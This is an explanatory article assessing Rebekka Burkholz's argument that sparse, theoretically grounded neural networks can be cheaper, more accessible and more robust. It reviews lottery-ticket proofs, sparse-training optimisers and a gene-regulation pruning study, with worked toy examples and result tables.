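# Rebekka Burkholz's case for sparse, well-understood neural networks as a route to robust and trustworthy AI

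## What Burkholz claims, and the ideas behind it

Rebekka Burkholz leads the Relational Machine Learning Group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. She studies neural networks, the kind of computer model behind today's chatbots, image recognition and protein-structure prediction. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called its weight, and training sets the weights through many small corrections on example data. The largest networks have many billions of weights. Burkholz argues that far fewer could be enough, and that theory can show how to build and train such small networks. She also argues that they would be cheaper, accessible to more people, better at coping with noisy data and more informative about whatever they model.

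She came to the subject from physics and mathematics, which she studied at TU Darmstadt. According to CISPA, she then wrote a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich on systemic risk (the danger that one failure sets off many others) and worked in biostatistics at Harvard's school of public health from 2019 to 2021. She joined CISPA in 2021 and has had tenure there since 2025.

### A network small enough to prune by hand

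A toy network with eight weights is enough to explain the technical terms in her argument. It has three inputs, called *a*, *b* and *c*, two hidden units in the middle and one output.

| Connection | Weight after training | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to first hidden unit | 2.0 | 1 |
| *b* to first hidden unit | 0.1 | 0 |
| *c* to first hidden unit | −1.0 | 1 |
| *a* to second hidden unit | 0.2 | 0 |
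| *b* to second hidden unit | −0.1 | 0 |
| *c* to second hidden unit | 0.1 | 0 |
| first hidden unit to output | 1.0 | 1 |
| second hidden unit to output | 0.1 | 0 |

Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output unit then computes a weighted sum of the values it receives. If all three inputs equal 1, the first hidden unit computes 2.0 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 1.1, the second computes 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the output is 1.0 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.12.

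The network is dense when all eight connections are present. Pruning removes connections by setting their weights to zero. A simple rule is to prune the weights closest to zero, here five of the eight. The column of ones and zeros is the mask, which marks the weights that stay. Sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero, so the pruned network has a sparsity of 62.5%. At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. For the same inputs, the pruned network gives 1.0 and the dense one gives 1.12. Training the three remaining weights further can often remove a difference like this.

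The pruned network is also easy to read. It computes 2*a* − *c* whenever that is positive and does not use *b*. This helps if *b* was only noise, since raising *b* from 1 to 2 shifts the dense network's output by 0.09 but leaves the sparse network's unchanged. If *b* carried real information, though, that information is lost. Pruning also does not reduce the effect of noise in *a*, because an error in *a* is still roughly doubled in the output of both networks.

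Suppose someone now resets the network to the random weights it had before training, applies the same mask and trains only the three remaining weights. If they reach about the accuracy of the whole network, they form a lottery ticket, a sparse subnetwork of a randomly initialised network that can be trained on its own. Finding the ticket this way still requires training the dense network first to get the mask, a limitation that matters a good deal for Burkholz's argument.

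Having many more weights than a task needs, called overparameterisation, often makes training easier. In a small network, a poor choice of which weights to keep can make training impossible. For example, a different mask could also keep three weights: the two large ones leading into the first hidden unit and the one from the *second* hidden unit to the output. No path would then connect any input to the output, so the output would be zero whatever the inputs, and training couldn't change it.

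### What she has said, and when

Burkholz's public case is spread across a press release, a grant description, talk abstracts, event notices and web pages, and the wording does not all come from the same person.

Most of the direct quotations come from the announcement of Burkholz's grant, *Artificial neural networks can be more efficient*, which Eva Michely of CISPA's communications office published on 5 September 2023. The European Research Council, the EU's funder of frontier research, had awarded Burkholz a Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros over five years for a project named SPARSE-ML. Burkholz told Michely that large networks "devour vast amounts of resources and computing power" and that "it's mainly big corporations that can afford to do this at the moment". She called the results of gigantic models "totally impressive", but she objects to the limited access and wants everyone to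 have "a chance to contribute to such an important technology".

In the announcement, Burkholz also said that compressing a model helps it transfer findings to new domains, handle noise in the data and learn from less data. But she added that "simply pruning existing neural network architectures is not enough" to achieve her goal of smaller models that also perform better in their own domain.

Some of the more careful passages are Michely's paraphrase, including the qualification that a single model may not be able to combine all the advantages and that Burkholz hopes to combine at least some. The English version is also more confident than the German. In English, Burkholz "assumes" that leaner networks can do better in their domain and will attempt to "prove" the benefits in biomedicine. In the German version, *Künstliche neuronale Netzwerke können effizienter sein* (2023), Michely writes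 that she suspects (*vermutet*) the first and will try out (*erproben*) the second. The German wording is probably more accurate, since the project had only just won its funding. The German opening describes small models *running* on everyone's devices, while the English describes people *developing* them there, which is much harder. Both versions end with the hope that people will be able to develop models on their own devices.

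CISPA's page for *SPARSE-ML*, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS as *Cascade Processes for Sparse Machine Learning*, has an undated project description written in the first person plural. In it, the group argues that the cost of large models prevents "global participation", and that their need for data limits their use in biomedicine, economics and the natural sciences. It also argues, as the press release does not, that the models' size makes computation hard for algorithms that deal with fairness, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors) and interpretability (how far a person can read from a network what it has learned or how it computes). The group promises models that are "robust to noise" and "provide insights into problems".

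Burkholz made the same complaint about cost in a talk, *Can Deep Learning Succeed at Small Scale?*, at the University of Lausanne on 30 October 2023. She gave it again on 25 April 2024 at a colloquium of the research centre CRC 1461, with an almost identical abstract that appears on the Relational Machine Learning Lab's *Outreach* page. The abstract lists three approaches: making networks sparse by pruning them early in training; building useful assumptions about a problem into the network's design, with biomedical applications; and training graph neural networks, which work on data made of nodes and links, better from scratch. Sparsity is thus one part, though the best known, of a wider programme for making deep learning work at small scale.

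Two of her appearances in 2025 are publicly documented only by notices from the hosts. On 19 June 2025, the German station detektor.fm released a conversation with her titled "Demokratie statt Datenmonopol" (democracy instead of data monopoly). According to the notice, she explains why deep learning must be democratised and why smaller models are "perhaps even better". On 2 October 2025, at the festivities for German Unity Day, she discussed AI in crises with Christian Seel, a state commissioner for civil-military cooperation and civil protection. The event's title presented a choice between real help and "black-box danger", but we cannot tell from it which side she took or what danger she had in mind.

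The group's current web pages focus on technical problems instead. CISPA's *Relational Machine Learning Group* page lists four faults of deep learning: its demand for computing power, need for large amounts of data, sensitivity to the settings that developers choose before training, and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. In the Relational Machine Learning Lab's *Open positions*, an undated job page, the group describes today's models as "difficult to interpret" and "vulnerable to attacks", and wants to reduce these problems through "sound theoretical insights". The lab's home page, with news up to July 2026, describes smaller networks that do well in noisy and changing environments and learn from very few samples. None of the three pages discusses who can afford large models, a part of her case that appears in the grant texts, the talk and the detektor.fm notice.

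### The argument in five premises

Put together, the statements make an argument with five premises, though Burkholz does not number them herself:

1. Only a few firms can afford to develop large models.
2. The size of these models burdens the algorithms meant to secure fairness, adversarial robustness and interpretability.
3. Compressed models can generalise better and handle noise better.
4. Pruning existing architectures is not enough, so theory must show how to train small networks.
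5. Such networks would serve the sciences and let more people take part in developing the technology.

Premises 2 and 3 both link small size to good behaviour, but they are very different claims. Premise 2 is indirect and concerns how much computation a remedy takes. In adversarial training, a standard defence, the developer trains the network on altered inputs. Finding each altered input typically requires running the whole network forwards and backwards several times, which multiplies the computation in every training step, and the total grows with the size of the network. The same defence therefore takes less computation on a small network. Premise 2 would still be true even if the small network were less robust than a large one before the developer applied the defence.

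Premise 3 is the direct claim that compression itself improves the model, with no separate remedy. One would check it by comparing a sparse and a dense network on the same noisy data, and check premise 2 by comparing their computing bills.

Burkholz's direct claim is also about noise, which is accidental, such as a blurred scan or a faulty reading. An attacker searches for the small change that does the most damage, so a network that tolerates noise can still fail under attack. The grant texts mention adversarial robustness only under premise 2. The CISPA group page comes closest to connecting the two, listing adversarial attacks among the faults the group wants to address and robustness to noise among the means. But the page describes the group's aims and does not claim that sparse networks resist attacks.

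The grant announcement's qualification that one model may not have all the advantages at once also applies to premise 3. Evidence that some sparse networks generalise well and others tolerate noise does not show that any one network does both. Each advantage needs its own test, ideally on the same network.

The argument about access depends on premise 4. A large company can train a huge network, prune it and give the small result away. Millions of people could then run it on a phone, but only the company could have made it. Burkholz wants people outside the big firms to develop models, so she needs small networks that can learn without starting from a large one. This leaves a gap in the support for premise 3, because the benefits she cites come from research on compressing models, which usually means starting with a large network and cutting it down. A network that was small from the start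 may or may not share those benefits.

Her proposal for training small networks goes back to her doctorate. In a cascade, the units of a network push one another past a threshold. This can happen in food trade, one of her early subjects. When a harvest fails, a country cuts its maize exports, its customers run short and cut theirs, and the shortage spreads. Burkholz published on such shocks in crop trade with her doctoral supervisor, Frank Schweitzer, in 2019. A neural network has the same basic structure. Each unit adds up what its neighbours send, compares the sum with a threshold (zero, in the toy network above), and either passes something on or sends nothing.

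Cascades can always be simulated on a computer, but towards the end of her doctorate Burkholz found a way to calculate them with formulas on random graphs, networks in which chance decides which units connect. In the SPARSE-ML description, the group treats neural networks as cascade models of this class. It expects the mathematics to yield better starting weights, better ways to steer training towards simple solutions (regularisation), and ways to change the course of training by rewriting the weights in terms of other variables (reparameterisation). These methods are meant to "compensate for the missing implicit benefits of overparameterization for learning".

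That last phrase is a concession that surplus weights help during training, so anyone who removes them has to supply that help another way. This is a demanding task for the theory, because formulas for random graphs fit a neural network most naturally before training, while its weights are still random, but training replaces that randomness with structure.

For premise 5, the main constraint is often a lack of data rather than money. Burkholz's group names gene regulation in cancer, drug design and international food trade as fields where there may be only a few hundred good measurements. The classical argument for a small model in such cases is that having fewer parameters gives it fewer ways to fit the noise in a small sample. Large networks often generalise well despite this argument, so it offers some hope that small models will do better but doesn't establish it. The group also wants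 to make up for missing data with existing knowledge of the field, and the gene regulation study that CORDIS lists under the grant combines pruning with such knowledge.

None of these written statements covers AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, or people losing control of such systems. Press releases and job advertisements would not usually cover these subjects, so the omission does not show what Burkholz thinks about them. She may well have said more in conversation. Theobald (2024), in *#CISPA@ICML*, announced a podcast in which she talks about how AI may affect society. CISPA's list of her 2026 publications also includes a workshop paper, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors: A Security Framework for Agentic Networks*, so she does work on at least the security of AI agents.

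## Whether theory can make small networks trainable

Burkholz's fourth premise holds only if theory can show how to train a small network without starting from a large one. Her earlier proofs showed only that good sparse networks exist inside large random ones. Training them has turned out to be much harder, and her own group has proved a limit on one way of doing it.

### Good subnetworks exist

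The proofs concern *strong* lottery tickets, which are made by pruning a network of random weights and do the task without training. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Malach and colleagues first proved that such tickets exist. Their proof needed an impractically wide random network, and other researchers soon reduced the width. Most of these proofs still needed the random network to have twice as many layers as the network it was meant to copy. They also covered only one activation function, the rule by which a unit turns its weighted sum into an output. That function was the ReLU, the cut-off at zero in the toy network above.

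Burkholz extended the theory in three papers in 2022. With Laha and colleagues, she proved in *On the Existence of Universal Lottery Tickets* that some tickets can serve a whole family of functions without further training. *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* covered the main types of network used for images. *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth* extended the proof to most activation functions. It also showed that a random network needs *L* + 1 layers, rather than 2*L*, to copy a target network with *L* layers.

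The construction approximates a target weight by adding up random weights. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.64, and the random network has six units that all compute the same value *x*. Their connections to the next unit have the random weights 0.83, −0.47, 0.31, −0.12, 0.56 and −0.74. Pruning the connections with weights −0.47, 0.31 and −0.12 leaves the next unit with an input of 0.83*x* + 0.56*x* − 0.74*x* = 0.65*x*, so the copied weight is off by 0.01.

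Six numbers have 64 subsets, and every further number doubles the count, so fifteen numbers have 32,768. A few more random weights therefore allow much more precision, and the random network has to be wider than the target only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the precision required. Each input exists only once, so one extra layer copies the inputs to supply the identical units, and each later layer produces the copies that the next one needs. The older proofs inserted a copying layer before every layer of the target, which doubled the depth.

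This helps only someone who already has the target network, because choosing the right subset requires knowing that the weight should be 0.64, and learning the value of every weight means training a good network first. In her own test, Burkholz trained LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and pruned it in twelve rounds to 18,600 weights and 97.99% accuracy. She then rebuilt this target out of random weights. The resulting ticket reached 97.78% accuracy but had 1.1 million weights, about four times as many as the unpruned LeNet (about 266,000). The older construction needed only 119,000 weights in this test. Burkholz points out that the new one uses fewer units and layers, which matter more for speed. In another test it also needed fewer weights (18,900 against 98,400).

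The pruning algorithms found only these large tickets, but it was unclear whether they were missing much sparser ones. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) tested this by hiding known sparse solutions in large random networks. For each unit of the solution, they found the unit in the large network whose random weights fitted best and overwrote it with the solution's values. They also adjusted the scale of the planted weights so that their size would not make them stand out. They then ran several leading pruning algorithms on three tasks: imitating a single ReLU, sorting points into concentric rings and tracing a helix.

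The algorithms found networks that were much less sparse than the planted ones, and they could not recover good tickets before training. The ReLU task gives the clearest evidence because it needs no planting. Any path of positive weights from input to output solves it, and a random path through five layers has a 1-in-32 chance of having only positive weights. A wide random network therefore contains many solutions, yet the algorithms did not find an optimally sparse one. Fischer and Burkholz concluded that the limits are "likely of algorithmic rather than fundamental nature". The tasks are artificial, but the algorithms showed similar trends on images.

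### Sparse training gets the signs wrong

A good mask does not solve the problem either. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, studied why a sparse network trains badly even when its mask comes from a successful dense-to-sparse run. They used ResNet50, an image network with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. At 90% sparsity, they took masks from three methods:

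- AC/DC alternates between training the whole network and training a pruned version.
- RiGL keeps the network sparse but regularly computes gradients for the missing connections too, and restores the most promising ones. (A gradient measures how the error changes as a weight changes, and training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.)
- STR starts dense and prunes gradually, with thresholds that it learns during training.

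The researchers then restarted each sparse network with only part of what the full run had learned. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the network starts with | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, for comparison | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Learned mask, final signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Learned mask, signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
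| Learned mask, final sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Learned mask, random start | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

When training starts from random weights, AC/DC's learned mask reaches 70.6% accuracy, below the 71.56% of a completely random mask. Adding the learned signs raises this to 74.88%. The sizes of the weights matter very little. The sparse network lacks the right sign, plus or minus, for each remaining weight, and dense-to-sparse methods settle most of these signs in the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). The result is striking, but it does not reduce the computation needed for training, because the signs still come from a dense-to-sparse run.

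A network with one input *z*, one hidden unit and one output shows why it is hard to find the right signs through sparse training itself. The hidden unit multiplies *z* by an incoming weight and applies the ReLU, and an outgoing weight multiplies the result. The task is to output *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so any two positive weights whose product is 1 solve it. Both weights start with the same absolute value, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

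If both weights start positive, training succeeds. But if the outgoing weight starts at −0.5 and the incoming one at 0.5, training raises the outgoing weight and lowers the incoming one at the same speed. They reach zero together and stay there, because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight.

A negative incoming weight causes a different problem. The hidden unit responds only to negative *z*, for which the correct output is 0, so training shrinks both weights. Examples with positive *z* would reveal the mistake, but they never activate the unit.

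Sign-In replaces every weight with a product of two numbers, *m* × *w*, and trains both. The product moves *m*² + *w*² times as fast as an ordinary weight would, so it can keep moving at zero, for instance when *m* is 1 and *w* is 0. If *m*² − *w*² is larger for the outgoing weight than for the incoming one, the outgoing weight reaches zero first and becomes positive while the incoming weight is still positive, and training then succeeds.

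Overparameterisation lets training succeed from a different starting point that would otherwise fail. Suppose the hidden unit has five inputs and only one matters. The other four keep the unit active on some examples while the important weight crosses zero, and they can be pruned afterwards.

| Outgoing weight | Incoming weight | Sparse | Sparse with Sign-In | Surplus inputs | Surplus inputs with Sign-In |
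|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| − | + | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| + | − | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| − | − | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

The last column comes from simulations with five inputs. With only two inputs, the combination sometimes failed.

Gadhikar and colleagues also proved that no other smooth way of rewriting the two weights can replace the surplus inputs. A negative incoming weight has to pass through zero to become positive. At that point the hidden unit outputs zero for every example, both gradients vanish and training stops, whatever variables are used to express the weights.

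The theorem covers only one hidden unit with one input, trained in infinitely small steps by methods that only reparameterise the weights. Larger steps could still jump over zero, and a method could add a connection for a while and remove it later. So the theorem does not prove that large sparse networks need a dense phase. It is still awkward for the SPARSE-ML plan, which lists reparameterisation among the ways to make up for missing surplus weights, because it shows that reparameterisation alone is not enough even in the smallest possible case.

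In practice, Sign-In helps a little. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, it raises the accuracy of a randomly masked network from 71.56% to 72.19%. AC/DC reaches about 74.7%, so Sign-In closes roughly a fifth of the gap. It raises the accuracy of a vision transformer at 50% sparsity from 69.31% to 70.62%, but makes ResNet50 slightly worse when used with the mask from STR. The method doubles the number of trainable parameters, although Gadhikar and colleagues cite an estimate that this adds only about 5% to the training time.

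### Newer optimisers

In Sign-In, noise and weight decay (a standard pull of all weights towards zero) shrink the difference between *m*² and *w*², after which small weights hardly move. Sign-In has to restore the difference at intervals, which disturbs training. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2025) drops the product altogether. Its method, HAM, follows every ordinary training step with a multiplication that enlarges a weight if the gradient favours its present sign and shrinks it quickly if not. The next ordinary steps can then carry the shrunken weight across zero. HAM needs no extra parameters.

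At 90% sparsity, a random mask reaches 72.72% with HAM, and AC/DC improves from 74.75% to 76.66%. With a tenth of the weights, AC/DC with HAM nearly matches an ordinary dense ResNet50, which reaches 76.72%. HAM also raises the dense network to 77.51%. This is excellent compression, but HAM helps AC/DC more than it helps the random mask, widening the gap between them from 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, so progress on sparse networks is not necessarily progress on training them from scratch.

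Dynamic sparse training is a compromise in which the network stays sparse throughout but periodically drops some connections and adds others. It can match the accuracy of dense training, but it needs up to five times as many epochs. *SparseOpt* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing methods save little or no training time. Burkholz is one of the paper's three senior authors.

They attribute part of the delay to batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the sum arriving at each unit to a standard size. A unit with few connections usually receives a smaller sum, so batch normalisation scales that sum up more, which also enlarges the unit's gradient. If *s* is the share of the unit's connections that are missing, the gradient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *s*). It doubles at 75% sparsity and grows tenfold at 99%. Since sparsity varies from unit to unit and changes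 with every new mask, this effect keeps disrupting training. SparseOpt cancels it by multiplying each unit's gradient by √(1 − *s*).

SparseOpt raises RiGL's accuracy on ImageNet at 90% sparsity from 73.88% to 74.41% after 90 epochs. After 270 epochs, RiGL reaches 75.26% with or without it. The correction therefore mostly speeds up training, and its gains are larger at higher sparsity.

The best evidence for premise 4 is one of this paper's baselines, SET, which adds new connections at random and so, unlike RiGL, never needs gradients from the dense network. At 90% sparsity, SET without SparseOpt reaches 73.69% after 90 epochs and 75.17% after 270. That is about as good as AC/DC without HAM, which trained for 100 epochs in a different set-up. So a network can do well without ever being dense, if it trains for long enough and can change its connections. Jacobs and colleagues regard this as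 overparameterisation too, but spread over time, since the network uses many more connections during training than it has at any one moment.

All these results come from convolutional image networks. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, are harder to prune. *HORST* (Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz, 2026) attributes this to AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers. AdamW tends to even out the sizes of the weights, but pruning works best when a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero. HORST adds a multiplication like HAM's but bases it on the steps that Adam computes instead of the raw gradient. If the multiplication came before Adam's rescaling, the rescaling would largely cancel it.

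At 90% sparsity, HORST raises the accuracy of the vision transformer DeiT-base from 68.86% to 76.83%, and that of DeiT-small from 59.64% to 69.41%. These are by far the largest gains in this line of work, although the researchers tuned HORST's extra settings and ran AdamW with its defaults. The vision tests also used AC/DC, so the networks were dense for part of training. In the language test, the researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, as a dense network and pruned it afterwards without retraining. After pruning, the model trained with HORST predicted text better than the one trained with AdamW. This makes HORST a promising way to prepare a language model for compression, but the group has not yet used it to show that a language model can learn while sparse.

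### Networks as cascades

According to the SPARSE-ML description, the mathematics of cascades will help. Treating a network as a cascade means following a signal from layer to layer and calculating its likely strength at each one. Suppose the random weights of a dense network are just large enough to keep the signal's strength (its variance) constant. If 90% of the connections are then pruned at random, each unit adds up a tenth as many terms, so the variance shrinks by a factor of 10 in every layer and by a factor of 100,000 over five layers. Multiplying the remaining weights by √10, or about 3.2, keeps the variance constant again.

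Several of the papers use calculations of this kind. SparseOpt's correction comes from one, and Burkholz uses a related argument to work out how much a small error in one weight can grow by the time it reaches the output. But the main results use other mathematics. The existence proofs rely on sums of random numbers, while the results for Sign-In, HAM and HORST rely on the paths that weights follow during training. The random-graph formulas from her doctorate have no visible role in these main results.

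### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems explain a good deal about which sparse networks exist and why they are hard to train, but much less about robustness. An existence theorem guarantees that the ticket's output stays within a small error ε of the target's for every input in a given range. If a disturbance changes the target's output by at most *r*, it changes the ticket's by at most *r* + 2ε. The ticket is therefore about as robust as the target. Fischer and Burkholz remark that the tickets that exist with high probability are rarely adversarially robust.

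HORST's main theorem comes closer to a guarantee, although the paper does not present it as one. It concerns a simplified optimiser and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs to get a score and decides by the score's sign. If such a classifier can separate the training examples, training leads towards the weights with the smallest total size that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. An attacker who can change each input by at most *r* can shift the score by at most *r* times that total size, so keeping the weights small protects the training examples against this kind of attack. The result does not extend to deep networks or new examples, and Jacobs and colleagues mention robustness only as something future optimisers might take into account.

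No theorem in these papers covers interpretability. The existence proofs use constructions that make networks harder to interpret, since they replace each meaningful weight with a sum of several random ones. The group pursues interpretable models by other means, such as DASH, a pruning method that uses biological knowledge.

The dense phases are the main problem for Burkholz's argument about access. AC/DC has to store and train the whole network for part of every run, so it needs a machine large enough for dense training and saves only some of the computation. This is not a great obstacle at the scale of these experiments, because each of HORST's vision runs used four data-centre graphics processors, which many universities can afford. But dense training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights is too expensive for most people, even for part of a run. Gadhikar and colleagues would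 like to make dense phases unnecessary, and they call closing the gap "a hard open problem".

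## Whether sparse networks are more robust and easier to interpret

Premise 3 requires a sparse network to behave better than a dense one, however it was obtained. Burkholz's group has tested this most directly in biology. In *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics* (2024), Hossain, Fischer and colleagues, including Burkholz as one of two senior authors, examined whether the connections left after pruning correspond to real relations between genes.

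### Reading gene regulation from a network

Cells control how active each gene is partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to the DNA near a gene. Biologists only partly know which factors regulate which genes. The researchers started from PHOENIX, a shallow network that predicts how each gene's activity will change from the current activity of every gene. If no path of non-zero weights leads from one gene to another, the first does not influence the second in the model. A sparse PHOENIX can therefore serve as a map of which genes regulate which.

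Their pruning method, DASH (Domain-Aware Sparsity Heuristic), gives every connection a score and removes the connections with the lowest scores. For a network with a single layer of weights, the formula is:

score = (1 − λ) × normalised size of the weight + λ × prior knowledge

The prior is 1 if existing research suggests a relation and 0 if not. A number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prior counts relative to the learned weight, and the researchers choose it by testing on held-out data. Suppose four connections have normalised weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and existing research supports the second and fourth. With λ = 0.5, their scores are 0.25, 0.65, 0.075 and 0.525. If two connections must be removed, DASH keeps the second and fourth, even though training made almost no use of the fourth. Pruning by size alone would keep the first and second.

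PHOENIX has two layers of weights, so DASH uses two kinds of prior. It scores the first layer guided by known interactions between proteins, then scores the second so that the two layers together match the known relations between factors and genes. Training and pruning alternate, and on the breast cancer and yeast data the first pruning step, at epoch 10, removes 90% of the weights.

The researchers checked the resulting map using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of real relations that the model contains and the share of absent relations that it leaves out. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because real relations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 possible relations exist, a model that contains no relations is 98% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing.

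The breast cancer data cover 11,165 genes in 186 patients, whom earlier researchers had arranged in a sequence that approximates the course of the disease. The yeast data follow 3,551 genes through the cell cycle. For both, the reference was a set of laboratory experiments that measure where transcription factors bind. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Uses prior? | Breast cancer: sparsity | Breast cancer: balanced accuracy | Yeast: sparsity | Yeast: balanced accuracy |
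|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense PHOENIX | no | 0.03 | 49.99 | 0.10 | 49.87 |
| SparseFlow | no | 95.70 | 49.70 | 95.22 | 49.89 |
| BioPrune (prior alone) | yes | 93.44 | 95.67 | 94.69 | 79.23 |
| DASH | yes | 92.71 | 95.69 | 97.18 | 88.43 |

SparseFlow, which prunes without prior knowledge, produced the sparsest network on the breast cancer data, but its map was no better than chance. The maps from all the other methods that ignored the prior were no better than chance either. Sparsity alone therefore did not produce a meaningful structure on real data.

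The dense network's 50% is less informative because the measure counts any non-zero weight as a relation, so a network that connects everything to everything scores 50% whatever it has learned. Comparing DASH with SparseFlow is more useful because they are about equally sparse.

Those two networks also predict gene activity in breast cancer equally well, with the same test error to three digits. Someone who judged them only by their predictions would have no reason to distrust SparseFlow's map. This is probably because there is too little data. With about 125 million ordered pairs of genes and only 170 time points for training, very different networks can fit the data equally well.

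Pruning without prior knowledge does better on simpler problems. *Discovery of slow variables in a class of multiscale stochastic systems* (2021) tested it on a simulated system in which only four of the observed quantities mattered for the slow dynamics. Pruning disconnected all the other inputs and kept those four. SparseFlow also reached about 71% balanced accuracy on simulated data with 350 genes. But data are usually scarce in the fields where Burkholz hopes small networks will help most.

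### How much comes from the prior

DASH may merely return the knowledge that researchers put in, and on breast cancer data it comes close to doing so. The best λ was 0.995 for the first layer and 0.95 for the second, and DASH beat pruning by prior knowledge alone by only 0.02 percentage points.

Hossain and colleagues reply that the reference experiments are separate from the prior, which for breast cancer comes from DNA sequences that look like binding sites. They add that on yeast, where the best λ was 0.75, DASH beat the prior alone by 9 points, so the data must have contributed something.

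The yeast result is weaker than it looks because the predicted binding sites in the prior and the binding measurements in the reference both come from a 2004 study by Harbison and colleagues. The researchers also ran a more independent check, using a network that Hackett and colleagues had derived from experiments that disturb individual transcription factors. DASH reached 66.8% on this check, compared with 64.5% for the prior alone and 51.6% for SparseFlow, so the data added only about 2 points to the prior's score.

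The researchers also warn that wrong prior knowledge could lead to a wrong model, and Fischer told the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that significantly flawed input can bias the results. In a test on simulated data, moving 20% of the prior's relations to random places lowered DASH's balanced accuracy from 91.1% to 86.2%, and moving 40% lowered it to 79.5%. Even at 40%, DASH had higher balanced accuracy than every method without a prior. But with 20% of the relations wrong, its prediction error more than tripled, from 0.0019 to 0.0067, compared with 0.0036 for the dense network.

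DASH can still suggest new hypotheses. In the breast cancer model, it highlighted signalling by heme, an iron-containing molecule, and gave large weights to two regulators, PBX1 and FOXM1, that drugs might target. The paper includes no laboratory experiments to confirm these hypotheses.

### Noise

Hossain and colleagues also describe their sparse models as more robust to noise, which they tested by adding random errors to simulated gene measurements. In the table, balanced accuracy is in per cent and prediction error in thousandths.

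| Method | Balanced accuracy at 0 / 5 / 10% noise | Prediction error at 0 / 5 / 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | 91.1 / 90.7 / 85.4 | 1.9 / 2.4 / 5.8 |
| SparseFlow | 72.8 / 70.9 / 63.8 | 2.9 / 3.6 / 5.1 |
| Dense PHOENIX | 54.8 / 51.8 / 50.1 | 3.6 / 3.0 / 3.5 |

DASH still maps the relations well under noise, but its predictions get much worse. At 10% noise, its prediction error is three times as large as without noise and clearly larger than the dense network's. The researchers also corrupted the prior in proportion to the noise, so at 10% noise, 10% of the prior's relations were wrong. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of noise, and the corrupted prior may explain part of DASH's decline. It can't explain why SparseFlow also falls behind the dense network, because SparseFlow uses no prior.

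Image networks provide more evidence for premise 3. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, trained networks on clean images or videos and tested them on versions with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. In all nine combinations of data and network, three methods of dynamic sparse training matched dense training or beat it by up to 2.7 percentage points.

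The sparsity levels, however, are far below those Burkholz's group aims for. The main results used 40% sparsity on three small image collections and only 10% on ImageNet and video. At 10%, a ResNet50 trained with RigL classified 38.7% of the corrupted ImageNet photographs correctly, against 38.4% for the dense network, and needed only about 5% less computation to train. On two of the smaller collections, the benefit generally appeared between 30% and 70% sparsity. Wu and colleagues leave high sparsity to future work, apart from a small test on pictures of clothing. In that test, a simple network with 95% sparsity reached about 25% accuracy on corrupted images and its dense counterpart reached 20%, both poor results for a task with ten classes.

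The experiments also suggest why sparsity helps. When the researchers filtered fine detail out of the test images, the sparse networks lost less accuracy than the dense ones, so they seem to rely less on that detail. Random noise mostly damages fine detail, and the sparse networks did make their largest gains against noise.

But Mixup, a standard 方法 that trains a network on blends of two images, improved accuracy on corrupted images more than sparsity did. It raised the dense network's accuracy from 51.7% to 54.8%, while sparse training without Mixup reached 52.6%. When both networks used Mixup, the sparse network's lead shrank from 0.9 points to 0.2, so dense networks may be able to get much of the benefit of sparsity by other means.

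### Unfamiliar data

Besides noisy images, a network may be given new kinds of data, such as drawings after training on photographs, which is called distribution shift. Wu and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on art and cartoons, where the dense network's accuracy was 37.8% and the sparse ones' was between 38.3% and 40.0%. Results were mixed on newly collected photographs, where the dense network averaged 71.8% and the sparse ones between 71.6% and 72.1%. All three sparse networks did slightly worse than the dense one on the subset whose photographs were selected most similarly to the original test images.

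*TAPIOCA* (2026) found a clearer pattern by removing whole layers from small test models. Removing layers did not help on familiar data, but removing four reduced the error by about 16 to 18% when the numbers in the task came from a range at least three times as wide as the original. The proposed explanation is that some layers distort unfamiliar inputs. This supports the idea that a smaller network can handle change better, but a network with fewer layers is not sparse in Burkholz's sense, and the benefit depends on removing the right layers.

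### Deliberate attacks

There is less reason to expect pruning by weight size to stop an attacker, because it removes the small weights and the attacker mainly exploits the large ones. Suppose the three inputs to the toy network with eight weights all start at 1, and an attacker can change each by 0.1. The attacker can then shift the dense network's output by 0.31 and the pruned network's by 0.30.

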